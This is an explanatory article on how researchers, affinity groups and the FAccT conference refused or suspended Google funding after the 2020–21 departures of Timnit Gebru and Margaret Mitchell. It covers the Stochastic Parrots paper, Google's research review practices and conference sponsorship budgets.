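# Refusing Google funding after the firings of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

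## The firings and the call to refuse Google's money

In the first half of 2021, several AI researchers and research organisations stopped taking money from Google after the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two computer scientists who led its Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020. Google says she resigned, but she says it fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken company rules, while her lawyers linked the dismissal to her complaints about race and gender equity. Luke Stark, a professor at the University of Western Ontario who studies AI's effects on society, declined a Google grant. Three groups for underrepresented AI researchers ended Google's sponsorship, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on AI's social effects, suspended it.

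### The Ethical AI team and its paper

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and formed the team in late 2017 to study the social harms of AI and get safeguards into Google's products. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already known for a study with Joy Buolamwini, then an MIT student, which found that commercial software for detecting gender in photos was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. The team stayed small, with about a dozen people, some of them social scientists. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), some of its work reached products. A conversation between a team member and a Gmail engineer eventually led Gmail to drop gendered pronouns from its suggested replies. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures, which left potential revenue to Microsoft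 and Amazon.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper behind the dispute, surveyed earlier studies and had no new experiments. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict words) are very expensive and do serious environmental harm, and that their training data is too large to document and overrepresents dominant and often prejudiced views. They also warned that people read meaning into fluent text that a model produces without understanding. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine already used one such model, BERT.

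Five of the seven original authors worked at Google. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk with nearly the same title as the paper, Bender (2021) lists all seven: herself, Gebru, Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The published paper has four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether".

### How Gebru left

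A week before Thanksgiving 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it by November 27. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a document of objections that he had orders not to send her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, as Simonite reports them, the document offered no specific edits. Its objections were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper. On the Monday after Thanksgiving, Kacholia replied by asking for confirmation that the paper had been retracted or the names removed.

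Gebru sent two emails the next day, December 1. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. The second email went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab her team was part of. In it she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results.

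Kacholia turned down the deal on December 2. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, gave the company's version in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full alongside Gebru's message to the list. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google identify every person consulted in the review, and had said she would leave if Google refused, on a date they could settle later. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote.

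The two sides agree on most of the sequence. Gebru made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, and Google ended her employment at once. They disagree about whether such an offer is already a resignation. Google's position is weaker here because Google chose the date and Kacholia gave Gebru's conduct as a reason, which an employer doesn't need to do when it is only accepting a resignation.

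Dean and Gebru differ more on the paper itself. Dean wrote that the authors gave reviewers a day's notice when the company requires two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said, in the message to the list and in an interview with MIT Technology Review, that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment, and had cited 128 works. Dean's complaint about missing citations convinced few researchers outside the company. Authors usually fix such gaps in revision, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Nobody has established who at Google decided to stop it, or why. Some employees suspected a turf fight with other "responsible AI" teams that were closer to the product side.

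### The petition and the first refusals

Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff group that grew out of a worldwide walkout in 2018 over the company's treatment of women, quickly published an open letter in support of Gebru. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that the letter had more than 1,400 signatures by December 4, nearly 600 of them from Google staff. The final count was 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 supporters in universities, industry and civil society. No Tech For Tyrants repeats those numbers and the letter's three demands in *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, a later pledge by students not to work for Google. The signatories wanted Dean, Kacholia and the others involved to explain to the Ethical AI team how they had rejected the paper. They also wanted a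 public account and "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", but the demands did not include Gebru's reinstatement.

Her own team did ask for it, in a letter that Alex Hanna, a member of the team, sent to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other managers on December 16. The letter also demanded an apology and Kacholia's reassignment. It said the team's research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", as quoted in Fortune (2020).

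VentureBeat (2020) reported on December 7 that some computer scientists were declining to review Google's AI papers until the company changed its stance on Gebru. Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation and relied on their unpaid reviewers, who could refuse this work without giving up any grants. A week later, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that universities and conferences should reconsider their ties to large companies and "the amount of money they're taking from them". She called for far more independent research, outside oversight, and legal protection for people doing AI ethics research inside companies, but she did not conclude that companies should do no such research.

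The same month, April Christina Curley, a former Google recruiter, made her own dismissal public. She had joined in 2014 to recruit from historically Black colleges and universities. Google fired her in September 2020, before the dispute over Gebru's paper began, according to The Root's *A Second Top Black Female Employee Reveals She Was Fired From Google*. Curley said on Twitter that the company had pushed her out for objecting to how it treated Black candidates, and that a manager had called her Baltimore accent a "disability". *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) reports that HBCU 20x20, which connects students at those colleges with employers, cancelled an agreement with Google over her posts.

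Curley did not work on AI, but Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), the three groups that later gave up Google's sponsorship, denounced her dismissal together with Gebru's and Mitchell's. (Gebru had co-founded Black in AI.) In 2022 Curley sued Google for racial discrimination, and other former employees joined. The case became a class action and was settled before any court ruled on whether Curley's account is true. A federal court approved the settlement in May 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, Ben Crump Law (2026), put it at $50 million. Google admitted no liability and, Newsday reported, strongly disagrees that it treated anyone improperly.

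### The "sensitive topics" review

Before December 23, 2020, the evidence that Google interfered with its researchers' findings came mostly from one paper and its authors. That day Reuters reported that the practice was wider, drawing on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Insurance Journal ran the story as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

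Google already checked papers before publication for things like trade secrets. Three employees said that in June 2020 it added a further round. Researchers now had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects, such as:

- face and sentiment analysis
- categorisations of people by race, gender or political affiliation
- bias in Google's own services
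- systems that recommend or personalise web content
- China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion and self-driving vehicles

The stated reason was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The clearest case is a paper on recommender systems, the software that picks what a YouTube user sees next. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the references to Google products are gone. In a second paper, researchers softened a remark about Google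 Translate's mistakes. In work for a third, researchers found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers removed a passage on how this could break copyright or European privacy law after company reviewers went over the draft.

Three altered papers are a small share of the year's output, which Dean put at more than 1,000 research projects, over 200 of them on responsible AI. But the new rule required consultation before a project began, and a count of altered papers misses any study that a researcher dropped or never proposed. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this review, so its story does not explain her exit. Still, if company lawyers and publicists could change a paper's conclusions, readers and conference reviewers had reason for concern about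 Google's research whether Gebru had resigned or been fired. Mitchell, who was still at the company, told Reuters that blocking publication on grounds out of line with proper peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

### Mitchell's firing

Google locked Mitchell out of its network about four weeks later, around January 19, 2021. She had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru and written a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In a statement that Kahn quotes, Google said its security systems had automatically locked her account after it "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". The Alphabet Workers Union, which Mitchell had joined, said it was concerned that the lockout was retaliation.

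Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), it cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies". It also said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers responded that Google fired her after she had raised concerns about race and gender equity at the company.

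The accounts of Mitchell's firing also overlap, since she did run an automated search. It is unclear what the files were, who received them, and whether Google would have fired an employee who did the same thing for a less awkward purpose. Only Google has the records that could answer the first two questions, which makes Mitchell's case harder to judge from outside than Gebru's. A company can also have both a sound security reason for a dismissal and a retaliatory motive.

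That same day Google told staff it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings. It announced that executives' performance reviews would take diversity into account, and Dean apologised for not having handled the matter "with more sensitivity". The company had also just put ten teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive. Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's research goals. A Google source later told Simonite that this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics, which is nearly the opposite of what the petition had demanded.

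### The Google Walkout letter

On March 8, 2021, Google Walkout for Real Change published a second open letter, "The Future Must Be Ethical: #MakeAIEthical". The December petition had addressed its demands to Google's management. This time the group appealed to people outside the company because it believed Google was "not committed to making itself better".

The group wanted state and national lawmakers to strengthen protections for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers Blog's *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers* quotes the group as calling existing law "wholly insufficient" for companies that develop technology. Sonia Katyal, a Berkeley law professor who had studied the question, had made a similar point to VentureBeat, saying that companies could hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them. A week earlier, a federal commission on AI chaired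 by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had also recommended protections for workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

The group made three requests of academic conferences, according to Inside Higher Ed. It asked them to require organisations that submit papers to include their publication approval policies, so that reviewers know what control an employer had over the text. It also asked them to refuse to review any paper that lawyers or similar corporate representatives had edited, and to decline sponsorship from organisations "engaged in retaliatory actions towards researchers". The group cited FAccT's decision to suspend Google's sponsorship days before as an example.

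The group asked more of universities and other research institutions, calling on them to pledge publicly to take no more funding from Google until the company committed to "clear and externally enforced and validated standards of research integrity".

The group proposed different tests for conference sponsorship and university funding. Conferences were to consider how a sponsor treats its researchers, and universities were to consider whether anyone outside Google could enforce rules on its research. Google might pass the first test by treating its staff better and still fail the second. The university pledge would also have been much harder to carry out. Too many institutions were "inextricably tied to Google funding", the group wrote, and many professors held joint appointments with the company, so refusing its money could mean giving up part of their own jobs.

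## The researchers and groups that turned Google down

Two days after the Google Walkout letter asked universities to stop taking Google's money, the company offered Luke Stark funding. He turned it down, and others soon gave up grants, invitations and sponsorship.

### Luke Stark's refusal

Stark had applied in late November 2020 for a Google Research Scholar award, an unrestricted grant of up to $60,000 for early-career professors. He told CNN he applied because Google seemed to be building a "potentially industry-leading ethical AI team". Gebru was out of the company within days. *Google wants to give researchers money*, KTVZ's syndicated copy of the CNN report, has the fullest account of what followed.

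On Wednesday, March 10, 2021, Google congratulated Stark and offered him the full $60,000. He had proposed to study how companies are introducing AI that detects emotions. This is close to sentiment analysis, one of the subjects Google's "sensitive topics" review covered. An outside professor with a Google grant would have had more freedom to study it than most of the company's staff.

His first thought, he said, was "I have to turn it down". Before answering, he talked to colleagues, who were ready to support him either way. The following Friday he thanked Google for its "vote of confidence" but turned the award down "in solidarity with" Gebru, Mitchell, the rest of their team and others who had been treated the same way. He said he looked forward to working with Google Research again once its leaders had reflected on their decision and "addressed the harms they've caused". They would also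 have to commit, "in word and deed", to critical research and to products that support equity and justice.

Stark objected to how Google had treated people, so better grant terms would not have changed his mind. He did not argue that the money would bias his study, which would have been hard to show for a grant without conditions. Google Walkout wanted standards that someone outside the company would enforce, while Stark would decide for himself whether Google had changed. That seems fair for one person choosing whom to work with, but it gave Google little to act on.

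He could afford to refuse because his department had enough money and the award would have been extra. Announcing the decision on Twitter, he noted that many people can't afford to turn down funding from Google or other companies. "All we can do is what we can reasonably do," he wrote. Gebru called the refusal "a pretty huge deal", especially from someone early in a career. Publicly rejecting one of the field's largest funders is risky for a junior professor, even in a well-funded department.

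A Google spokesperson said the company had given more than 6,500 academic and research grants over the previous 15 years, and that Stark was the first person to decline one. His refusal was unusual, but the number of refusals is a poor measure of how many researchers objected to Google, because those who already objected would not have applied. In Stark's case, the firings came between his application and the offer. Stark thought the discontent was "wider spread than even the company realizes".

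Two months after Stark's refusal, Queer in AI, an organisation for queer AI researchers, gave up Google's sponsorship. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) describe that decision in *Queer In AI*, a longer study of the group. Stark is one of the paper's more than 40 authors.

### Vijay Chidambaram and Hadas Kress-Gazit

Google's count leaves out objectors like Vijay Chidambaram, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018 for a research project. He told CNN that "in good conscience" he could no longer accept money from a company that treated its employees this way, and that he would not seek more until it changed. He had no offer to reject, so nobody can say how much money he gave up. Chidambaram studies storage systems, and Google had no obvious reason to soften anyone's conclusions on that subject. He objected to Google as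 an employer, and would presumably have done so whatever his field.

In January 2021, Google invited Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, to an invitation-only online robotics research event. She grew more reluctant as it approached. In March she gave up this access to Google's researchers when she and another academic announced on Twitter that they would not attend. KTVZ quotes her as calling the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell "a real fiasco" and adding, "Nobody apologized to them yet even."

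Google's executives had apologised, but not for the dismissals. Sundar Pichai said the company's handling of Gebru's exit had "led some in our community to question their place at Google" (Fortune, 2022), and Dean expressed regret for a lack of sensitivity. Neither conceded that Google had been wrong to part with Gebru. Kress-Gazit's complaint is therefore reasonably well founded.

A professor loses much less by missing an online event than by giving up a grant, so more people could do what she did. Missing an event also puts less pressure on the company, which can invite someone else.

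### The joint statement of May 10, 2021

Organisations that turn down funding have more to lose than a single professor, and other people depend on the money. On May 10, 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP jointly announced that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google.

Black in AI grew out of the 2016 NeurIPS conference in Barcelona, where Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, among 5,500 attendees. She founded the group the next year with fellow computer scientist Rediet Abebe, according to the group's own history. It held a yearly workshop alongside NeurIPS and paid for researchers to travel there. Black in AI (2020) listed Google in the top tier of sponsors for that year's workshop, together with Apple, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, and DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company.

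Queer in AI began as an informal meetup at NeurIPS in 2017 and had about 870 members by 2023. Volunteers run its workshops and social events, and it helps queer applicants pay for graduate school applications. It has also pressed conferences and publishers to correct the names of trans authors on their earlier papers.

Widening NLP (WiNLP) holds a yearly workshop for people from underrepresented groups who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. In 2021, about 95% of its event costs went toward participants' travel, lodging, registration and internet access, according to WiNLP's *Sponsor Policy*. Mitchell sat on WiNLP's advisory board from 2022 to 2025 (WiNLP, 2024).

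Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP objected just as firmly to the dismissal of April Christina Curley, the recruiter who had no part in the dispute over AI ethics. Their statement therefore cannot be explained only as a group defending one of its own, though Gebru's role in founding Black in AI gives a sceptic some reason to see it that way. The groups wrote that they did not exist "to merely increase the representation" of their members in AI, but also to create safe environments for them and protect them from mistreatment. They considered Google's conduct incompatible with that purpose and believed it set a dangerous precedent for the "research, advocacy, and retaliation" that the field would permit.

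The benefits sponsors receive strengthen this argument. Queer in AI gives them short speaking slots and recruiting booths at events, along with the résumés of members who agree to share them. Google was therefore paying partly to recruit the people the groups had promised to protect. In *Queer Approaches to AI and Computing with Arjun Subramonian*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, the Queer in AI organiser Arjun Subramonian said they could tell when they didn't want to send people from their community to a company, and that the group rejects sponsors for this reason. Stark's grant gave Google no such benefits in return.

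The groups had probably read his refusal before they wrote. He had mentioned "all those who've been in similar situations", and they expressed solidarity with "the countless others who've been in similar situations". They also said their break with Google would last until it "addresses the harm they've caused", which was close to the condition he had set.

But their demands went further than his. They wanted Google to protect research integrity, be more transparent and allow research critical of its products, beginning with the changes that Google Walkout had demanded. They also expected the company to hire and support diverse voices, honour ethical principles, and respect Indigenous and minority communities' data and sovereignty. Most of these demands are too general for anyone to judge when Google had met them. The clearest was for the outside enforcement that Google Walkout had called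 for in March. The groups did not ask Google to reinstate Gebru, Mitchell or Curley. They offered to meet Google's leaders and described a good-faith meeting as a first step.

Queer in AI also objected that Google Scholar, the company's search engine for academic papers, kept displaying trans authors' former names, a grievance the joint statement left out. Subramonian said that Google cited a need for accuracy and proposed that authors ask each publisher to correct the name before Scholar updated it. But publishers were slow to respond, and the procedure left trans authors to do the work and exposed them to harm. Subramonian called this "another big reason we wanted to separate from Google".

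### What the groups gave up

Queer in AI had received $20,000 from Google the previous year and Widening NLP $15,000, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021). The article doesn't include a figure for Black in AI. None of the three groups had rejected a corporate sponsor before.

Google's $20,000 made up a little over a sixth of Queer in AI's new income in 2020, according to accounts that Ovalle and colleagues published. The group spent only about $33,500 that year and began 2021 with roughly $131,000, so, like Stark, it was in a good position to refuse. Its new income rose in 2021, from about $117,500 to $151,000, helped by $33,000 in donations.

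The loss was harder to absorb the next year. Donations fell to under $14,000, and new income of about $107,000 barely covered spending of $101,000. In the 2021/22 academic year the group had helped 81 people apply to graduate school, at an average of about $870 each, so another $20,000 would have paid for roughly 23 more. Of the recipients who answered a survey, 40% said the aid had saved them from skipping groceries or bills. Stark chose to give up money for his own research, but when a group refuses funding, much of the loss falls on members and applicants who may have had no say. That is a real objection to asking every such group to do the same, though it doesn't make this group's decision wrong, since the people it helped might have ended up working at Google.

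### Whether the groups took Google's money again

Google gave Queer in AI $7,500 in 2018, $20,000 in each of the next two years, and nothing in 2021 or 2022. DeepMind, which VentureBeat described at the time as "also a Google company", had been giving $20,000 a year too and continued to do so in 2021 and 2022. Queer in AI had therefore halved the money it took from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

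There is an argument for treating DeepMind differently from Google Research, because the groups had written about their relationship with Google Research, and DeepMind was then a separate lab that had not employed Gebru or Mitchell. But a boycott puts less pressure on Alphabet if one of its companies can still be a sponsor and reach recruits. The distinction also disappeared in 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Gebru's old lab.

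Ovalle and colleagues concede that relying on corporate sponsors may call Queer in AI's independence into question, and that much of its money still came from large technology companies they consider complicit in oppression. Apple and Microsoft each gave $20,000 in 2022. By then, Queer in AI had dropped or turned down many sponsors, including Google, over ethical concerns. Other funding was hard to find, because many members were students with little to give and many scientific funders excluded queer people from their diversity programmes.

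It is unclear whether Queer in AI has taken Google's money since 2022. The NeurIPS 2025 programme lists a *Google Talk* (NeurIPS, 2025) in a workshop that Queer in AI shared with Women in Machine Learning and LatinX in AI. Google had sponsored the other two groups' workshops the year before, as Google Research (2024) announced, and may have got the slot through them. The programme entry doesn't mention payments.

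Black in AI did not list Google among its funders in 2023. It named five foundations and three companies: Etsy, GSK and Microsoft (Black in AI, 2023). This is consistent with a lasting refusal, but Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Nvidia had also disappeared from the list since 2020, and the group had not announced a break with any of them. Something besides the dispute with Google was probably changing its funding. It is not clear whether the group took Google's money in other years.

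Black in AI paused its NeurIPS workshop and travel grants in 2025. Its leaders said in *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) that they wanted to evaluate their work and find forms of support they could sustain. By then, the group had spent over $2 million helping more than 600 researchers attend major conferences. Its leaders did not mention Google, and nothing suggests that the refusal four years earlier led to the pause.

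Widening NLP responded by changing how it chooses sponsors. Under the policy it adopted for 2022, organisers start with the previous years' sponsors and any new nominations. If several people are concerned about a company, the board and chairs discuss it, and the organisers vote on whether to remove it. The policy requires a simple majority of organisers in one place and two-thirds of the chairs in another. Either way, a company stays on the list unless enough people vote against it, so a few objectors could not keep Google out for long. The largest companies pay $10,000 or $20,000, depending on the benefits they want. Widening NLP also attaches a disclaimer to sponsors' events, stating that it does not endorse its sponsors "as employers", which partly addresses the worry about recruitment while letting the group keep the money.

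Public records do not show whether Google returned as a sponsor under these rules, but its researchers took part in the workshops. WiNLP (2023) lists speakers from Google Research and Google DeepMind, and according to WiNLP (2024), a Google Research scientist who spoke in 2024 also advised the group. Widening NLP chooses speakers independently of sponsors, so their participation is not evidence of sponsorship. It does show that the group had stopped taking Google's money without cutting ties with its employees.

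### Google's response

Google made no public concession to Stark or the three groups. It is unclear whether its leaders took up the offer of a meeting.

Jeff Dean addressed the loss of trust at a staff meeting in early 2021, before the joint statement. An employee asked about outside researchers who planned to read Google's papers "with more skepticism now". Dean replied that the way to regain trust was to "continue to publish cutting-edge work in many, many areas", including responsible AI. KTVZ reports that Google also outlined changes to its internal research and publication practices at the meeting.

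Dean's answer did not address people's worry about what Google removed from papers before publication. More papers could show that the company still did first-rate research, but readers still couldn't tell which passages a lawyer had taken out. Publishing the rules for approving papers, which Google Walkout wanted conferences to require, would have been a more direct answer. The management structure did not help either, because Marian Croak, who had taken over the ethics teams, reported to Dean, and thousands of petitioners had demanded an explanation from him and other executives.

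The sums refused were trivial to Google, and it could still sponsor the larger conferences. John Langford, president of the machine learning conference ICML, said in March 2021 that Google could sponsor that year's meeting, although the organisers were discussing their future policy. NeurIPS planned to judge sponsors against guidelines it had not yet set. In 2024, Google Research was a top-tier sponsor of ICML and paid for the Women in Machine Learning and LatinX in AI workshops there.

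## FAccT's suspension of Google and its later votes on sponsors

FAccT dropped Google about ten weeks before the three groups did. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018. Gebru had co-founded the conference and served on its first Executive Committee, and both she and Mitchell had organising roles in the 2021 programme. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper Google had told Gebru to retract, was also on that programme, so without the suspension Google would have been a named sponsor of the meeting where it appeared.

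### The suspension in March 2021

The decision came very late for a conference that ran online from March 3 to 10. People had been asking for days whether FAccT would keep Google's sponsorship, according to VentureBeat. A week after Google fired Mitchell, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the programme committee, tweeted that FAccT would pause the relationship. Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University and the conference's sponsorship co-chair, confirmed the pause a few days later. He told CNN that Gebru had no part in the decision.

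Ekstrand explained briefly that the Executive Committee had concluded that Google's sponsorship in 2021 would "not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede FAccT's Strategic Plan, which includes the goal of remaining an independent conference "not beholden to anyone". The committee did not publicly accuse Google of retaliation or censorship. Unlike Stark and the three groups, it set no conditions for Google's return, and it promised only to revise its sponsorship policy for the next year. This limited position was easier to defend, because the committee had no way of finding out why Google had acted as it did, but it gave the next year's organisers no criteria for deciding whether Google could return.

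The suspension also applied only to sponsorship. Google's researchers could still attend and present their work, Ekstrand told Inside Higher Ed. He would not say whether FAccT refunded Google, so it isn't clear that the conference gave up any income that year. DeepMind remained a sponsor, so Alphabet kept a place at the conference, as it had at Queer in AI.

ICML and NeurIPS, the two big machine learning conferences, did not go even as far as FAccT in the spring of 2021. Both had listed Google or other Alphabet companies as $20,000 and $10,000 sponsors the year before, and Google employees sat on their organising committees. NeurIPS was planning to revise its sponsorship rules because of another sponsor, Huawei, which had reportedly made a system for Chinese authorities that detected Uighur Muslims.

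FAccT had a stronger reason to act than either of them, since Gebru and Mitchell worked on exactly the questions it exists to discuss. Its rules on sponsors had some influence elsewhere. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) compared the practices of other conferences and found no policy at ICML, but the main conference on computational linguistics had adapted its own directly from FAccT's.

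### The approval procedure and the 2022 vote

The 2021 decision had been up to the small Executive Committee. For 2022, FAccT gave the much larger Steering Committee a say. FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for that year sets out the procedure:

1. The sponsorship chairs email the Steering Committee the name of a proposed sponsor.
2. Members have at least a week to object. An objection has to be specific to that sponsor, cite evidence and argue that the money would impede FAccT's mission.
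3. A returning sponsor goes to a vote if at least two members object. A new sponsor always goes to a vote.
4. Members get a ballot with a link to the objections, and vote to accept or decline.
5. The sponsor is in unless a quorum (half the members plus one) votes and most of the non-blank votes are to decline. If too few people vote, the Executive Committee can still decline the sponsor by a majority in a separate ballot.

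The chairs then send the sponsor a summary of the discussion.

These rules favour acceptance, since a tied vote would let a company in. Barocas and Hildebrandt counted 72 people on the Steering Committee in 2023, which would make the quorum 37. If exactly 37 members voted and none left the ballot blank, it would take 19 votes to keep a company out.

In 2022 the committee rejected two potential sponsors, Google and Meta. Google's exclusion had outlasted the immediate anger of early 2021, and this time a much broader group had made the decision. But the committee accepted DeepMind, which, like Google, was owned by Alphabet. DeepMind gave $75,000, the highest sponsorship amount, which entitled it to every sponsor benefit, including eight free registrations, thanks in the opening and closing remarks, and the contact details of attendees who agreed to share them.

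Barocas and Hildebrandt warned that FAccT might end up rejecting only companies that had recently been in a public controversy, even if other sponsors had much in common with them. The procedure probably makes this more likely, because every objection has to be about one sponsor, so nobody has to explain why Google is worse than Amazon, which also gave $75,000 that year.

### What the 2022 conference would have lost

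FAccT 2022, held in Seoul and online, cost $786,500. It took in $775,000, of which $187,000 came from registration fees and $365,000 from sponsors. The remaining $223,000 was a one-time gift from a fund of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind the conference.

Seven companies gave $260,000, or 71% of the sponsorship. DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI each paid $75,000; Naver, LG and Twitter each paid $10,000; and Microsoft paid $5,000. The other $105,000 came from three foundations: Luminate ($75,000), Sloan ($20,000) and MacArthur ($10,000).

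Barocas and Hildebrandt put the cost of the essentials at $386,500, nearly $200,000 more than the registration fees. This figure seems to be wrong, because the five items they call essential (the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and ACM's fee) add up to $336,500 in their table. The $50,000 difference equals the budget for invited speakers, which they count as inessential. The gap between fees and essentials was therefore closer to $150,000.

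The table uses the lower figure and assumes that nothing else about the conference would have changed.

| Funding in 2022 | Income | Shortfall against full costs | Left after essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | $775,000 | $11,500 | $438,500 |
| Without one $75,000 sponsor | $700,000 | $86,500 | $363,500 |
| Without any corporate sponsors | $515,000 | $271,500 | $178,500 |
| Without the ACM gift | $552,000 | $234,500 | $215,500 |
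| Without corporate sponsors or the ACM gift | $292,000 | $494,500 | –$44,500 |

FAccT could have coped with losing one large sponsor, though with some difficulty. The top sponsorship price of $75,000 was about 40% of what the conference spent on travel support and accessibility grants. The vote may have cost it quite a lot, since Google and Meta would have brought in another $150,000 if each had paid the top price.

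Refusing all corporate money would have been a different matter. The 2022 conference could still have gone ahead, but with $178,500 for catering, speakers, grants and diversity programmes that actually cost $450,000. Without the ACM gift, it could not have paid even for the essentials at that year's fees. To cover them from registration alone, FAccT would have had to raise 80% more in fees from the same number of people, many of them students. (ACM covers any loss and keeps any surplus, so one bad year would not have closed the conference.)

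Public funding would not easily have replaced the companies' $260,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt cite Klaudia Jaźwińska, who surveyed 25 leading computer science conferences and found that the US National Science Foundation typically gave $15,000 to $25,000. Matching the companies' money would have taken at least 11 grants of $25,000.

### The 2023 review

The Executive Committee had commissioned Barocas and Hildebrandt to "engage seriously" with proposals that FAccT take sponsorship only from foundations. If FAccT kept taking corporate money, they were to develop clear rules and criteria for it. Their remit covered only sponsorship of the conference, not company grants to its presenters. Ekstrand took part ex officio. A fourth member, Chelle Adamson, resigned in June 2022.

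Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review acknowledges that he is "himself conflicted". Two of the six people on the Executive Committee had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, one to Google and one to Microsoft. So did 18 of the 72 on the Steering Committee, seven of them with ties to Microsoft. A quarter of the votes can easily tip a close ballot, especially when a tied vote favours the sponsor. The committee still rejected Google and Meta in 2022, which suggests that company ties did not control that result, but those ties could have affected how it treated less notorious sponsors.

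Four Steering Committee members, Seda Gürses, Lilly Irani, Linnet Taylor and Michael Veale, had already asked for a strict conflict-of-interest policy to govern who writes and approves the sponsorship rules. Many of the review's 22 recommendations also address conflicts of interest. Members should not vote on a sponsor or its direct competitors if they work for the sponsor, receive its funding or have relatives there. The Executive Committee should have at most one member from industry, and the Steering Committee at most two from any one organisation, which would have removed five of the seven people with Microsoft ties. Steering Committee members should also publish their funding and declare that they act as individuals, as Executive Committee members had done since April 2022.

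The review did not propose the detailed criteria the Executive Committee had asked for. Barocas and Hildebrandt knew of no conference that had managed to write such criteria. A 2018 campaign against the data-analysis company Palantir's sponsorship of a privacy conference had called for "rigorous criteria", but none resulted. Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that scores technology companies on human rights, covers only some possible sponsors, and any pass mark would be hard to justify. Barocas and Hildebrandt also expected fixed criteria to single out the wrong cases, invite legalistic disputes and make it look as if the conference endorsed every sponsor it accepted.

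Their alternative was to let the general and sponsorship chairs judge each sponsor against the Strategic Plan, with a vote if two committee members objected. FAccT would add a disclaimer that taking money does not imply endorsement. This is practical, but the disclaimer would have limited effect. According to the review, rejecting a sponsor signals that FAccT finds its behaviour illegitimate. If so, a company accepted through the same process can reasonably claim to have passed some kind of test.

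Barocas and Hildebrandt did not recommend relying on foundations alone, partly because much foundation money also comes from technology fortunes and FAccT would compete with civil society groups for it. They wanted registration fees to cover the essentials, so that no sponsor could threaten the conference's existence. They also suggested quotas for each type of funder, ideally with industry giving less than the others, and a cap of 20% of total funding for any one sponsor.

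The 20% limit would have changed almost nothing in 2022, when the four largest sponsors each gave 20.5%. It would also make a foundation-only conference harder to run, because it requires at least five sponsors and FAccT had only three foundations that year. Without the companies, Luminate would have supplied 71% of the sponsorship.

Other recommendations were that FAccT should publish its budget online, with the amount each sponsor gave, and announce sponsors early enough for people to decide whether they still want to come. Since sponsors get a list of possible recruits, universities, governments and civil society groups should be able to apply for a similar one. Sponsorship chairs should be fairly senior, ideally with tenure, because they may have to say no to powerful companies.

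### What FAccT adopted

As of August 2023, the Steering Committee had not yet approved the recommendations. It is unclear whether it ever voted on them, but FAccT's later policies give a fairly good idea of what happened.

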